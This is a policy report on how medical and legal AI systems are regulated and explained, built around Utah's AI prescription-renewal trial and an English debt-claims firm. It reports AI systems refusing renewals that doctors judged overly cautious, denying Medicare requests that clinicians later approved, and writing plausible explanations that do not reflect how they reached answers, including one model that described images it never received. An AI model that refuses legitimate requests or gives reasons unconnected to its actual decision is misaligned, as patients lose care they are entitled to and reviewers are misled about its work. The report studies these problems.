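# Governing how expert AI systems reach conclusions in medicine and law

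## What it means to govern an AI system's expert reasoning

An expert AI system is software that produces professional judgements, such as diagnoses, prescription decisions or legal advice. Governing such a system means deciding what it may do, checking how it reaches its conclusions as well as whether they are right, and holding a person or company responsible for the result. Societies have long governed doctors and lawyers through licences, supervision and discipline. Software now does some of the same work, but some of these methods suit it better than others.

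### A prescription and a debt

A patient in Utah with no refills left for her blood pressure tablets opens a website that the company Doctronic built for a state trial of AI prescription renewal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a chatbot confirms her identity, asks about her prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. The trial covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, including hypertension, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing the system's decisions in August 2026.

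The system works from her answers and a record of what pharmacies have dispensed to her. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add. It might include kidney tests, which matter because the kidneys clear some blood pressure drugs, or a series of readings showing that the dose now pushes her pressure too low. It might also show a recent pregnancy, which makes some drugs dangerous. The Office still advised against requiring the full record. It argued that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states may issue some refills on the dispensing history alone. But it conceded that missing history does the most harm in chronic illness.

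The legal example is a plumber in England whose customer owes him £2,000. He turns to Garfield, a firm that recovers debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield in May 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, described the steps on Garfield AI's podcast. The plumber uploads his invoice and contract. The software checks that he has a valid small debt claim and that the limitation period (the time allowed for suing) has not run out, and it works out what interest he can seek. It then drafts a polite reminder or a formal letter threatening court action. If the customer still doesn't pay, it drafts the claim form and the particulars, which state the grounds of the claim. The plumber approves the papers and the software files them with the court. The next step depends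 on whether the customer pays, ignores the claim, admits it or defends it.

Both cases involve the same few parties. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, typically a hospital, law firm or court, uses it. Doctronic and Garfield each fill both roles, which makes them simpler than most. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes products that one company builds, another fine-tunes and a third extends with plug-ins, with no clear line of accountability to a regulator. A licensed professional reviews the output or relies on it, the patient or client bears the consequences, and the regulator grants permission and can withdraw it.

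Most professional use is more modest than either case. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February and found that 72% had at least one use for AI in practice. The survey's headline figure of 81%, which JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* repeated as the share using AI in their work, also includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Some 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and only 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

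Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases the figure in its title on more than 700 respondents. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys reported using AI at least weekly, chiefly for research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents. Firms' control over AI lags behind its use, and most firms had no formal AI policy or training programme in an autumn 2025 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals reported by LawNext (2026).

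### How the system gets to an answer

Nearly all these systems start from a general language model, a program that learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The developer adapts it with further training on medical or legal material, or simply with written instructions. Many developers add retrieval, in which software fetches documents relevant to each question and adds them to the model's input. Some split the job among several agents, which are models that each have their own task and pass work to one another. The model may write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that comes before or alongside its answer. Besides answering, the system sometimes takes an action, such as sending an order to a pharmacy.

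Google's research system AMIE divides its work between agents. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a version in which one agent talks with the patient and consults a treatment plan that another agent writes after working through hundreds of pages of clinical guidelines. According to the physician Eric Topol in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the system drafts four plans and merges them into one, a process he compares to the board of specialists who settle a cancer patient's treatment. A later version for video calls, described in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), has a third agent that picks out clinical signs from picture and sound. Doctronic's own researchers, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, describe a system of more than 100 agents with separate clinical roles in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025). Together,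 these agents take a history, list at least four possible diagnoses and propose a plan.

Garfield's founders instead gave the language model as little to do as they could. Long, the firm's chief technology officer, explains in the podcast episode Garfield AI's *Daniel Long* that hand-written if-then rules handle the court procedure and the limitation check. The language model only extracts facts (dates, amounts and line items) from what the user supplies. Long's reason is that a language model is unlikely to be right 100% of the time, and he does not want the way a claim proceeds to depend on probabilities. Young approves documents before they go out.

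Every hand-over in these chains is a place where somebody can step in.

| Stage | Blood pressure renewal | Unpaid debt | What someone can control there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts going in | Patient's answers, dispensing record | Invoice, contract, user's answers | Which facts must be on file before the system proceeds |
| Rules and documents | List of eligible drugs | Court procedure and limitation, written as code | Who writes them and keeps them current |
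| The model's task | Decide whether a renewal raises any concern | Extract facts | How much the model decides, and whether the system stores a trace |
| Answer | Renew, or pass to a doctor | Draft letter or claim form | Whether a professional checks it first |
| Action | Order goes to the pharmacy | Papers go to the debtor or the court | Who can stop it, and how quickly |

The upper rows deserve more attention than they usually get, because a regulator can act there without understanding the model. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic prescribed for high blood pressure, can upset the body's salts. The Utah Office proposed that patients renewing it should have a recent blood test on file and see a doctor around day 90. That rule improves the basis for the decision however the software works. Control over documents has its limits. Topol points out that guidelines suit most patients but not all, and that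 many rest more on expert opinion than on evidence. A system that follows guidelines faithfully will also reproduce their faults.

### Right answers on bad grounds

Controlling an AI system's reasoning means checking whether it reached its answer on grounds that a competent professional would accept, while controlling outcomes means checking whether the answer is right. A hospital project from the mid-1990s is still the best reason to doubt that checking outcomes is enough, however thoroughly it is done.

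Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But a separate program that produced readable rules, trained on the same kind of data, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

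The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it but abandoned the networks anyway, because they could not tell what other misleading patterns the networks had learned (perhaps pregnancy also seemed to lower risk, for the same reason). They chose logistic regression, which also had the asthma fault but let them correct it by changing a single number.

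Setting aside some of the patients and testing the model on them would not have caught this mistake. The asthmatics in that group had also gone to intensive care, so the model would have scored well because of its mistake. A trial in which the model decided admissions would have exposed it, but would have harmed asthmatics in the trial. The argument for examining a model's reasoning therefore rests on a fairly narrow point. Outcome tests show how a system performs on cases like the ones tested, and using the system can change the cases it encounters.

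In *Mirage*, a newer example, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also produced plausible explanations of images it had never received. The model had picked up cues in the wording and structure of the questions, and those cues don't come with a new patient's X-ray.

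Reading a model's explanation helps catch errors, though less than one would hope. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, tested four small open models on breast X-rays. On one exam, a model correctly chose the category that calls for further imaging, but its explanation described a normal breast. Scoring only the answer would reward this model despite the contradiction. Another model also described a normal breast and wrongly chose the category for normal, so its reasoning was consistent but would still have sent the patient away. On the harder of the two tasks, the answer and explanation agreed and were both wrong in most cases, so checking only for consistency would have missed most of the errors.

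Expert review of the reasoning steps themselves is more thorough. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, cites a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model diagnosed correctly 95% of the time, but about 68% of its reasoning traces contained clinically incorrect steps. That is alarming, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and researchers have to measure that separately.

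The same trap could arise in the running cases. Suppose a renewal system approved every patient who had collected her tablets on time. It would be right about most patients but wrong about the one who became pregnant in the spring. Or suppose a debt system accepted only invoices less than six years old. It would handle ordinary contracts correctly but wrongly refuse some claims under a deed, for which the law allows twelve years. (Young says that Garfield's software handles deeds.) Both systems would score perfectly on a test set that contained only ordinary patients and contracts.

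Outcomes are also hard to measure, because nobody knows at the time whether a renewal was right. Developers therefore often rely on the concordance rate, the share of cases in which the AI and a human professional make the same decision. Hayat and colleagues compared Doctronic with clinicians over 500 online urgent-care visits and found that the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The clinicians had received the AI's notes before they saw the patient, so some of that agreement may be due to the AI's influence.

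### Why medicine and law are hard places for this

Plenty of software gives right answers for poor reasons, usually with little consequence. Poor reasoning matters more in medicine and law, partly because the work requires a licence, which makes a particular person answerable for it. Without that person, there may be no one to hold responsible. The Utah Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, reasoning that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

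The American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 policy holds that AI in patient care should operate under physician oversight, JUCM reported. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) keeps responsibility for clinical judgement with physicians. Utah is testing how much physician oversight is needed. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually run without human review.

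Both professions also owe people reasons. A patient needs them to consent to treatment, and the next doctor needs them to continue the treatment. A claimant has to tell the debtor the basis for the claim, and a judge's reasons let a higher court find mistakes. Language models write reasons easily, so a system can appear to meet this duty by giving reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

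People who depend on an expert AI system's answers are badly placed to notice its mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) put 32 difficult real patient cases to seven leading AI systems and had physicians grade all 224 responses. Performance was poor throughout, and the failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty. Patients who need such a system are unlikely to have the expertise to tell these answers from good ones. Mistakes can also take time to show. Failing kidneys may cause no symptoms for months after a careless prescription renewal, and a badly drafted legal claim can look fine until the debtor defends it, when the limitation period may already have run out.

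### What carries over from governing people

An American doctor earns an accredited degree, passes national examinations and trains under supervision. A licence then sets the scope of practice, the hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform there, and a state board can fine or suspend the doctor or revoke the licence. Solicitors in England and Wales go through a similar process: they pass examinations, complete supervised work experience and answer to a regulator. Both doctors and solicitors keep files that let an investigator review their work. Penn LDI has compared the medical arrangements with possible AI counterparts, drawing on a 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman and three co-authors to license AI somewhat as states license clinicians.

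AI systems can take the same kinds of examinations as students, but their results mean less. An examiner can assume that a student who answers questions about an X-ray has looked at it, but cannot assume this of software, because a text-only model has beaten radiologists on such questions. Supervised practice transfers better to AI systems. Bressman and his co-authors suggest a "residency" in selected health systems, though this depends on supervisors forming their own view before they agree with the machine.

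Scope may be easier to enforce on software than on people. A prescription-renewal system can be restricted to a fixed list of drugs, and Garfield's system declines any claim that isn't for a small debt. These limits have to come from outside the model, because a general language model will attempt almost any task. Records could also improve if the deployer stores what the system received and produced at each stage.

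Continuing competence is harder to assess because a developer can change its system in an afternoon, whereas a doctor of fifty is still recognisably the person who passed the examination at twenty-six. When reviewing doctors judged 31% of Doctronic's refusals to renew overly cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the tuned system would not be quite the one the doctors reviewed. The licensing proposal includes an annual rerun of the tests, which seems too infrequent for a product that can change between one patient and the next.

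Discipline carries over least from human experts to AI systems. Software has no livelihood or reputation to lose, as a doctor does, so the threat of discipline has to fall on a company or a professional. Bressman and his co-authors would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable while a system works under restriction or does riskier tasks, and would shift liability to the developer as the system's autonomy grows. Suspension is more powerful than it is with people because a regulator can take every copy out of service at once, although every copy keeps making the same mistake until the regulator acts.

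## Finding out which rules apply to a system

No single law covers expert AI systems, so whoever has to control one must first work out which laws apply. That depends mostly on five things: whether the output is used by a professional or by the patient or client, what data goes in, how directly the output drives the decision, how fast somebody must decide, and whether the law reserves the task for licensed people. In American medicine, the first four largely determine whether software is a medical device. Separate laws govern who may practise medicine or law, and a system can fall under these as well as device law.

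The questions apply to each function of a product separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate one function as a device but not another, so a hospital that buys a single AI assistant may have to classify each of its functions.

### The American test for clinical decision support

In the US, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of device law. The term means software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a particular patient. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a function escapes only if it meets all four of these criteria:

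1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
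4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, explains how the agency reads the criteria and gives dozens of examples. Where the criteria concern data, much depends on how raw the input is. A potassium level in the patient's record is medical information, but software that works out the level from the test instrument's electrical response is a device. One glucose result from a laboratory is also medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA concedes that information and patterns lie on a continuum. Copying data into the patient's record doesn't change its status, so five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart recorder are still a pattern.

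The third criterion separates advice from instruction. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat passes because the doctor still chooses. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails because it gives a specific diagnosis that someone is expected to act on.

A function that meets all four criteria does not need FDA review before sale. In effect, the doctor's ability to check the reasoning replaces the agency's check on the product. This is a concern with language models because they can so easily produce reasons for a conclusion.

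### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington found no fundamental shift.

The clearest change concerns software that offers only one recommendation. The 2022 guidance required a list of options, which made little sense where only one treatment was suitable. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that a tool is still a device if it gives one recommendation when other suitable ones exist. The FDA could also decide later to enforce the rules against software that meets these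 conditions, since it has only said that it does not intend to.

Covington notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". A definition alone would not solve the problem, because doctors often want help judging whether only one treatment suits a patient. A developer would have to answer that question before it knew whether its product was exempt.

The FDA moved time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. It reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have corrected it. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test may escape enforcement, but software that uses the same data to predict trouble within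 the next 24 hours is a device. Nobody outside the agency knows where between these two cases a decision becomes time-critical.

The revision contains no new policy for tools that patients use themselves. The FDA restates that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and refers developers to its other policies, some of which waive enforcement for low-risk products. A 2019 draft proposed such a waiver for some patient decision support, but neither final version included it. The revision also has no specific rules for generative AI, although the FDA had promoted it as an AI measure.

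### Five products, sorted

The table applies the test to five kinds of product. The first three follow the FDA's examples closely, while the entries for prescription renewal and the general chatbot are inferences from the guidance.

| Product | User | Data going in | What comes out | Urgent? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment options for high blood pressure | Doctor | Diagnosis and test results | Options matched to guidelines | No | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |
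| Draft radiology report | Radiologist | Radiologist's written findings | Summary with one proposed diagnosis | No | No enforcement, if only one diagnosis is appropriate |
| Sepsis alarm | Nurse or doctor | Patient's record | Alert | Yes | Device |
| Prescription renewal without human review | Patient | Patient's answers, dispensing record | Decision to renew or refer | Usually not | Device on the guidance's wording |
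| General chatbot | Anyone | Anything the user types | Anything | Varies | Depends on the maker's stated purpose |

A small design change can move a product to another row. If the report-drafting tool analyzed the scan itself, and not only what the radiologist wrote about it, it would become a device.

Prescription renewal is harder to classify. As long as a doctor reviews each of Doctronic's decisions, one can argue that the system only makes a recommendation to a health professional. Once that review ends, no professional receives the recommendation, so the exemption for decision support cannot apply. Covington lists AI-generated renewals among the new products that the FDA has not directly addressed. Utah's regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state suspends named rules for a company's trial, cannot settle the question because a state cannot waive federal device law.

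### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for developers, clinicians and the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

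*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) centers on a grid with two axes. The first measures how independently a function acts, in four steps: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second measures how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. The developer would need more evidence as either rises.

The examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show how this differs from ranking systems by autonomy alone. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding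 "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it is likely to go, since a chat that starts with general information can end by telling the patient what to do. Products for patients might rank higher because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

The grid suits expert AI better than the four criteria, which sort products into devices and non-devices with little in between, but it doesn't replace them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that a developer still cannot use the grid to determine whether a function is a device, or how a place on it corresponds to the three existing risk classes for devices. Formal policy could take years, as key guidance did after the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

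The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of a product, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through, because it has offered a similar trade-off for other devices but been reluctant to make it. The approach also depends on good monitoring, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already too loose.

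The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but asked the FDA not to apply them to software that isn't legally a device. In its October response, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Other comments addressed who should answer for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This would take some responsibility off doctors, whom the four criteria treat as the main safeguard.

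It is unclear how many generative AI devices the FDA has authorised. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics, however, counts UpDoc, a patient follow-up product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a generative AI device. UpDoc uses a language model to handle the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. The two accounts are compatible if the FDA regards the protocol, and not the chat, as the device.

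### State law

Federal device law covers products, while states decide who may practise. Renewing a prescription generally requires a licensed prescriber, so a system that renews prescriptions must be allowed to do so under state law, even if the FDA has no objection to it.

States are also writing rules specifically for AI. Legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Manatt Health reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). By the end of July, governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told hospitals to expect rules to differ from state to state for the next one to two years. He fears that companies facing 50 sets of rules will decide that small states are not worth the effort.

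A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for supporting tasks. A California law from the same year forbids AI products from using terms that suggest they hold a health care licence. The Illinois law depends on what the system does, but a chatbot could comply with the California law by removing those terms, without changing its conversations otherwise. A hospital group operating in several states therefore has to classify a system by function in each state and check its wording too.

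### Europe's two routes to high risk

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and design for human oversight. Medical and judicial AI qualify as high-risk in different ways.

A medical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment. EU law has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations, so the tool that lists blood pressure treatments could be high-risk in the EU even if it is exempt in the US.

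For courts, the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The list covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting for it, uses to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, or a law firm's own research tool. The same software can therefore be high-risk when a judge's clerk uses it but not when the claimant's solicitor does. This distinction is defensible because the judge's decision binds people, but a mistake in the solicitor's research may still reach the judge.

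A listed use can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. A tool that sorts incoming court papers could qualify. A system that profiles individuals can never be exempt, and a developer that relies on an exemption must document why. These exemptions apply only to listed uses, so medical devices cannot qualify for them.

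In 2026 the EU agreed amendments that delay the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as those in courts, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Existing device law still applies in the meantime. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements, so a developer should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

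### When software advises a client

Whether the law of legal practice applies to a system depends mostly on who performs the task and how closely the output fits one person's situation, and little on data or speed.

American states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers. Definitions vary, but publishing general information, such as a web page that explains eviction, is usually lawful. Applying the law to someone's own facts and telling them what to do often counts as practising law, so a chatbot that reads a tenant's lease, asks when the notice arrived and recommends a defence is much more likely to break the rules. If a lawyer reviews the advice and gives it to the tenant, the lawyer is practising and is responsible for the result.

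In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare legal documents, was practising law without a licence. The state legislature responded by exempting software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This made the same program lawful as long as it carried the notice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside.

England and Wales restrict much less. The law reserves a short list of activities for authorised people and firms, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. General legal advice is not on the list, so an unauthorised company could use AI to tell the plumber whether his customer owes him interest. Starting the court claim for him would be conducting litigation, which is why authorisation matters for a firm like Garfield.

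### The chatbot that no category catches

Suppose the Utah patient uses a general chatbot instead of Doctronic. She enters the names of her tablets and her last few blood pressure readings, and asks whether to stay on the same dose. The chatbot asks sensible questions and tells her to stay on it. This is much the same judgement that Utah set up a supervised trial to examine, but probably no medical regulator has looked at the chatbot.

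US and European medical device law, like the EU's AI Act, classifies a product largely by its intended purpose, meaning what the maker says or shows it is for. Instructions, advertising and sales claims all count as evidence. A company that offers a general assistant and disclaims medical use can stay outside these rules, even if many people use it for medicine. MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. It also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. Someone with a legal claim could ask the same chatbot to draft it. If they filed it themselves, English law would treat them as a person conducting their own case.

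It makes sense to consider a product's purpose. Otherwise, a medical textbook or a search engine might need clearance as a device, and no developer can test a general product for every use people find for it. This argument is weaker for chatbots because, unlike a textbook, they can ask about symptoms and tailor their answers. A chatbot's developer may also be able to see from usage data what people ask it to do.

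It can also be hard to tell which rules apply to tools for professionals. Hardian Health considers it unclear whether OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, is a medical device, decision support exempt from device rules, or neither. Its makers may intend it for looking up research, but a doctor can describe a patient and receive a single diagnosis. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks the FDA identified. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who follows the field, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

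The EU's AI Act closes part of the gap by placing the developer's duties on an organisation that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose. A court that set up a general chatbot to apply the law to its cases would take on those duties once they take effect. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so a patient asking about her own tablets would not be covered.

This failure is hard to see from outside. Makers of medical devices must report serious injuries to regulators, but the maker of a product that isn't a device has no such duty, so a harmful answer may become known only through a lawsuit or a news report. The signs are easier to find inside a hospital or law firm. They include patient details pasted into general chatbots, a "research tool" whose answers go straight into treatment notes, and client letters that nobody remembers drafting. Whoever is responsible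 for the system should apply the five questions to how people actually use it, and treat the maker's label as one piece of evidence.

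## Deciding what explanation is owed, and to whom

Many rules on expert AI systems require someone to explain a decision, but the explanations are for different readers, and one text rarely serves them all. A doctor checking a recommendation looks for mistakes. The patient wants to know what happens next and whether she can object. A regulator cares less about any one decision than about how the system behaves over thousands of them, and a court wants to establish who did what and whether they took enough care.

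### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose the software refuses to renew the Utah patient's tablets. She takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. This morning she typed in a home reading of 96/58, which is low, and reported feeling dizzy when she stands up. The software passed her request to a doctor. (All the details here are invented, including the cut-off.) The doctor needs something like this:

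> Lisinopril 20 mg daily was not renewed. The patient entered a blood pressure of 96/58 today and reports two weeks of dizziness on standing. Rule 12 requires referral for anyone with symptoms and an upper reading below 100. Kidney function, potassium and earlier readings were not available. The system has not assessed the dose.

The doctor can check each line with the patient. The list of missing facts may be the most useful part, because it shows where the doctor has to do work that the software couldn't. The patient has no use for rule 12:

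> We have not renewed your lisinopril. The blood pressure you entered is low and you told us you feel dizzy, so your dose may now be too high. A doctor will phone you by 5 pm today. If you entered the reading wrongly, tell us and we will look again.

This lets her correct a fact and tells her what to expect. To consent, she also needed to know, before she answered any questions, that software would decide, which records it would use and how to reach a doctor instead.

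The regulator's version is mostly about other patients:

> Version 4.2 of Rule 12 has been in use since 3 August. In September the system stopped 212 of 9,400 requests under this rule. Doctors later renewed 61 of them at the same dose. Refusal rates by age, sex and language are attached.

A Medicare trial shows why a regulator needs totals. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't. The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials. Each denial could have come with a plausible reason, and nobody reading them one at a time would have seen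 the pattern.

Now suppose that nobody phoned the patient, she ran out of tablets over the weekend and she had a stroke. If she sued, the court would need an account like this, with stored records to support it:

> On Friday 11 September at 10:42 the system applied rule 12 to the answers in exhibit A. At 10:43 it placed the request in Dr Lee's queue. Nobody opened it until Monday at 9:15. The patient received no advice about what to do if she ran out.

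An expert witness would add an opinion on whether a careful prescriber would have allowed her a few days' supply. The refusal itself may have been correct. The case would depend on the unopened queue, which is missing from the explanations for the doctor and the patient.

The plumber's debt claim also calls for different explanations for different people. Suppose the software declines his claim because the invoice is seven years old. A supervising solicitor needs the date from which the software counted and the limitation rule it applied. The plumber needs to be asked whether the customer paid any part of the bill within the six-year limitation period. If so, the period started again from that payment and he may still have a claim. The Solicitors Regulation Authority requires solicitors to give clients information in a way they can understand, so that they can make informed decisions. Citing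 the Limitation Act 1980 wouldn't be enough to meet that requirement. A judge hearing the debt claim needs legal grounds and evidence. The software would matter to a court only if the plumber sued the firm for turning away a good claim.

A deployer that writes one explanation for everybody will usually write it for the doctor or solicitor, because they are on site. Patients then ring to ask what their letter means, and the complaints team can't tell which version of the system was running. Identical wording on every refusal is also a bad sign, because it suggests the text doesn't depend on the case.

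### What each form of explanation lets a reader check

An explanation can take several forms, and each leaves something out.

| Form | In the refused renewal | What the reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Link to a guideline on low blood pressure | Whether the source is real, current and supports the advice | Whether the source influenced the decision |
| Weights on input factors | The reading counted most, then the dizziness | Whether the system relied on something irrelevant | Why the factor mattered |
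| Counterfactual | "Had the reading been 105, we would have renewed" | Whether a wrong fact changed the result | Whether the cut-off is sensible |
| Reasoned opinion | A paragraph arguing that the dose may be too high | Whether the argument is sound | Whether the argument produced the decision |
| Documentation of the model | Intended patients, training data, test results | Whether the system suits this clinic's patients | Anything about this patient |

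The weight of each fact is exact only in an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. For more complex models, separate software has to estimate the weights. A common method, the Shapley value from game theory, adds the patient's facts to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each fact moves the result.

Suppose a statistical model had made the decision instead of rule 12. It gives the average patient a risk score of 0.10 and this patient 0.62. An attribution method might attribute 0.30 of the difference to the low blood pressure reading, 0.17 to the dizziness and 0.05 to a late refill. These figures add up to the whole difference, which makes them look more certain than they are. Low blood pressure causes dizziness, so the split between those two depends partly on how the method fills in a fact it leaves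 out.

Counterfactuals avoid much of this. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for them in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), largely because they help a person contest a decision without understanding the model. Anyone who can run the system can produce one by changing a fact and running it again (several times for a language model, which may answer the same question differently). But most decisions have more than one counterfactual. The patient would also have got her tablets if she hadn't reported dizziness, and somebody has to choose which of the two she hears about. A counterfactual also tells her what to type next time to get the tablets, which is a real problem in a service that relies on patients' own answers. This is a reason to invite corrections without showing patients the cut-off.

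Doctors and lawyers are used to giving each other reasoned opinions. Readers tend to want both a good argument and a true account of how the writer reached the conclusion, but a language model can give a good argument without accurately describing how it reached its own.

### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to review

To meet the fourth American criterion for exempt decision support, software must be meant to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that the developer supply the following, in the software or its labelling:

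- the intended use, including which professionals and which patients the product is for;
- the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- the logic and validation, meaning a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- the knowns and unknowns for the patient in question, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

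Developers may take another approach if it lets the professional carry out the review. Complexity and trade secrecy don't excuse them from giving the background. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests starting with the facts that matter most to the decision. Some developers may have to run user tests to check whether the explanation works.
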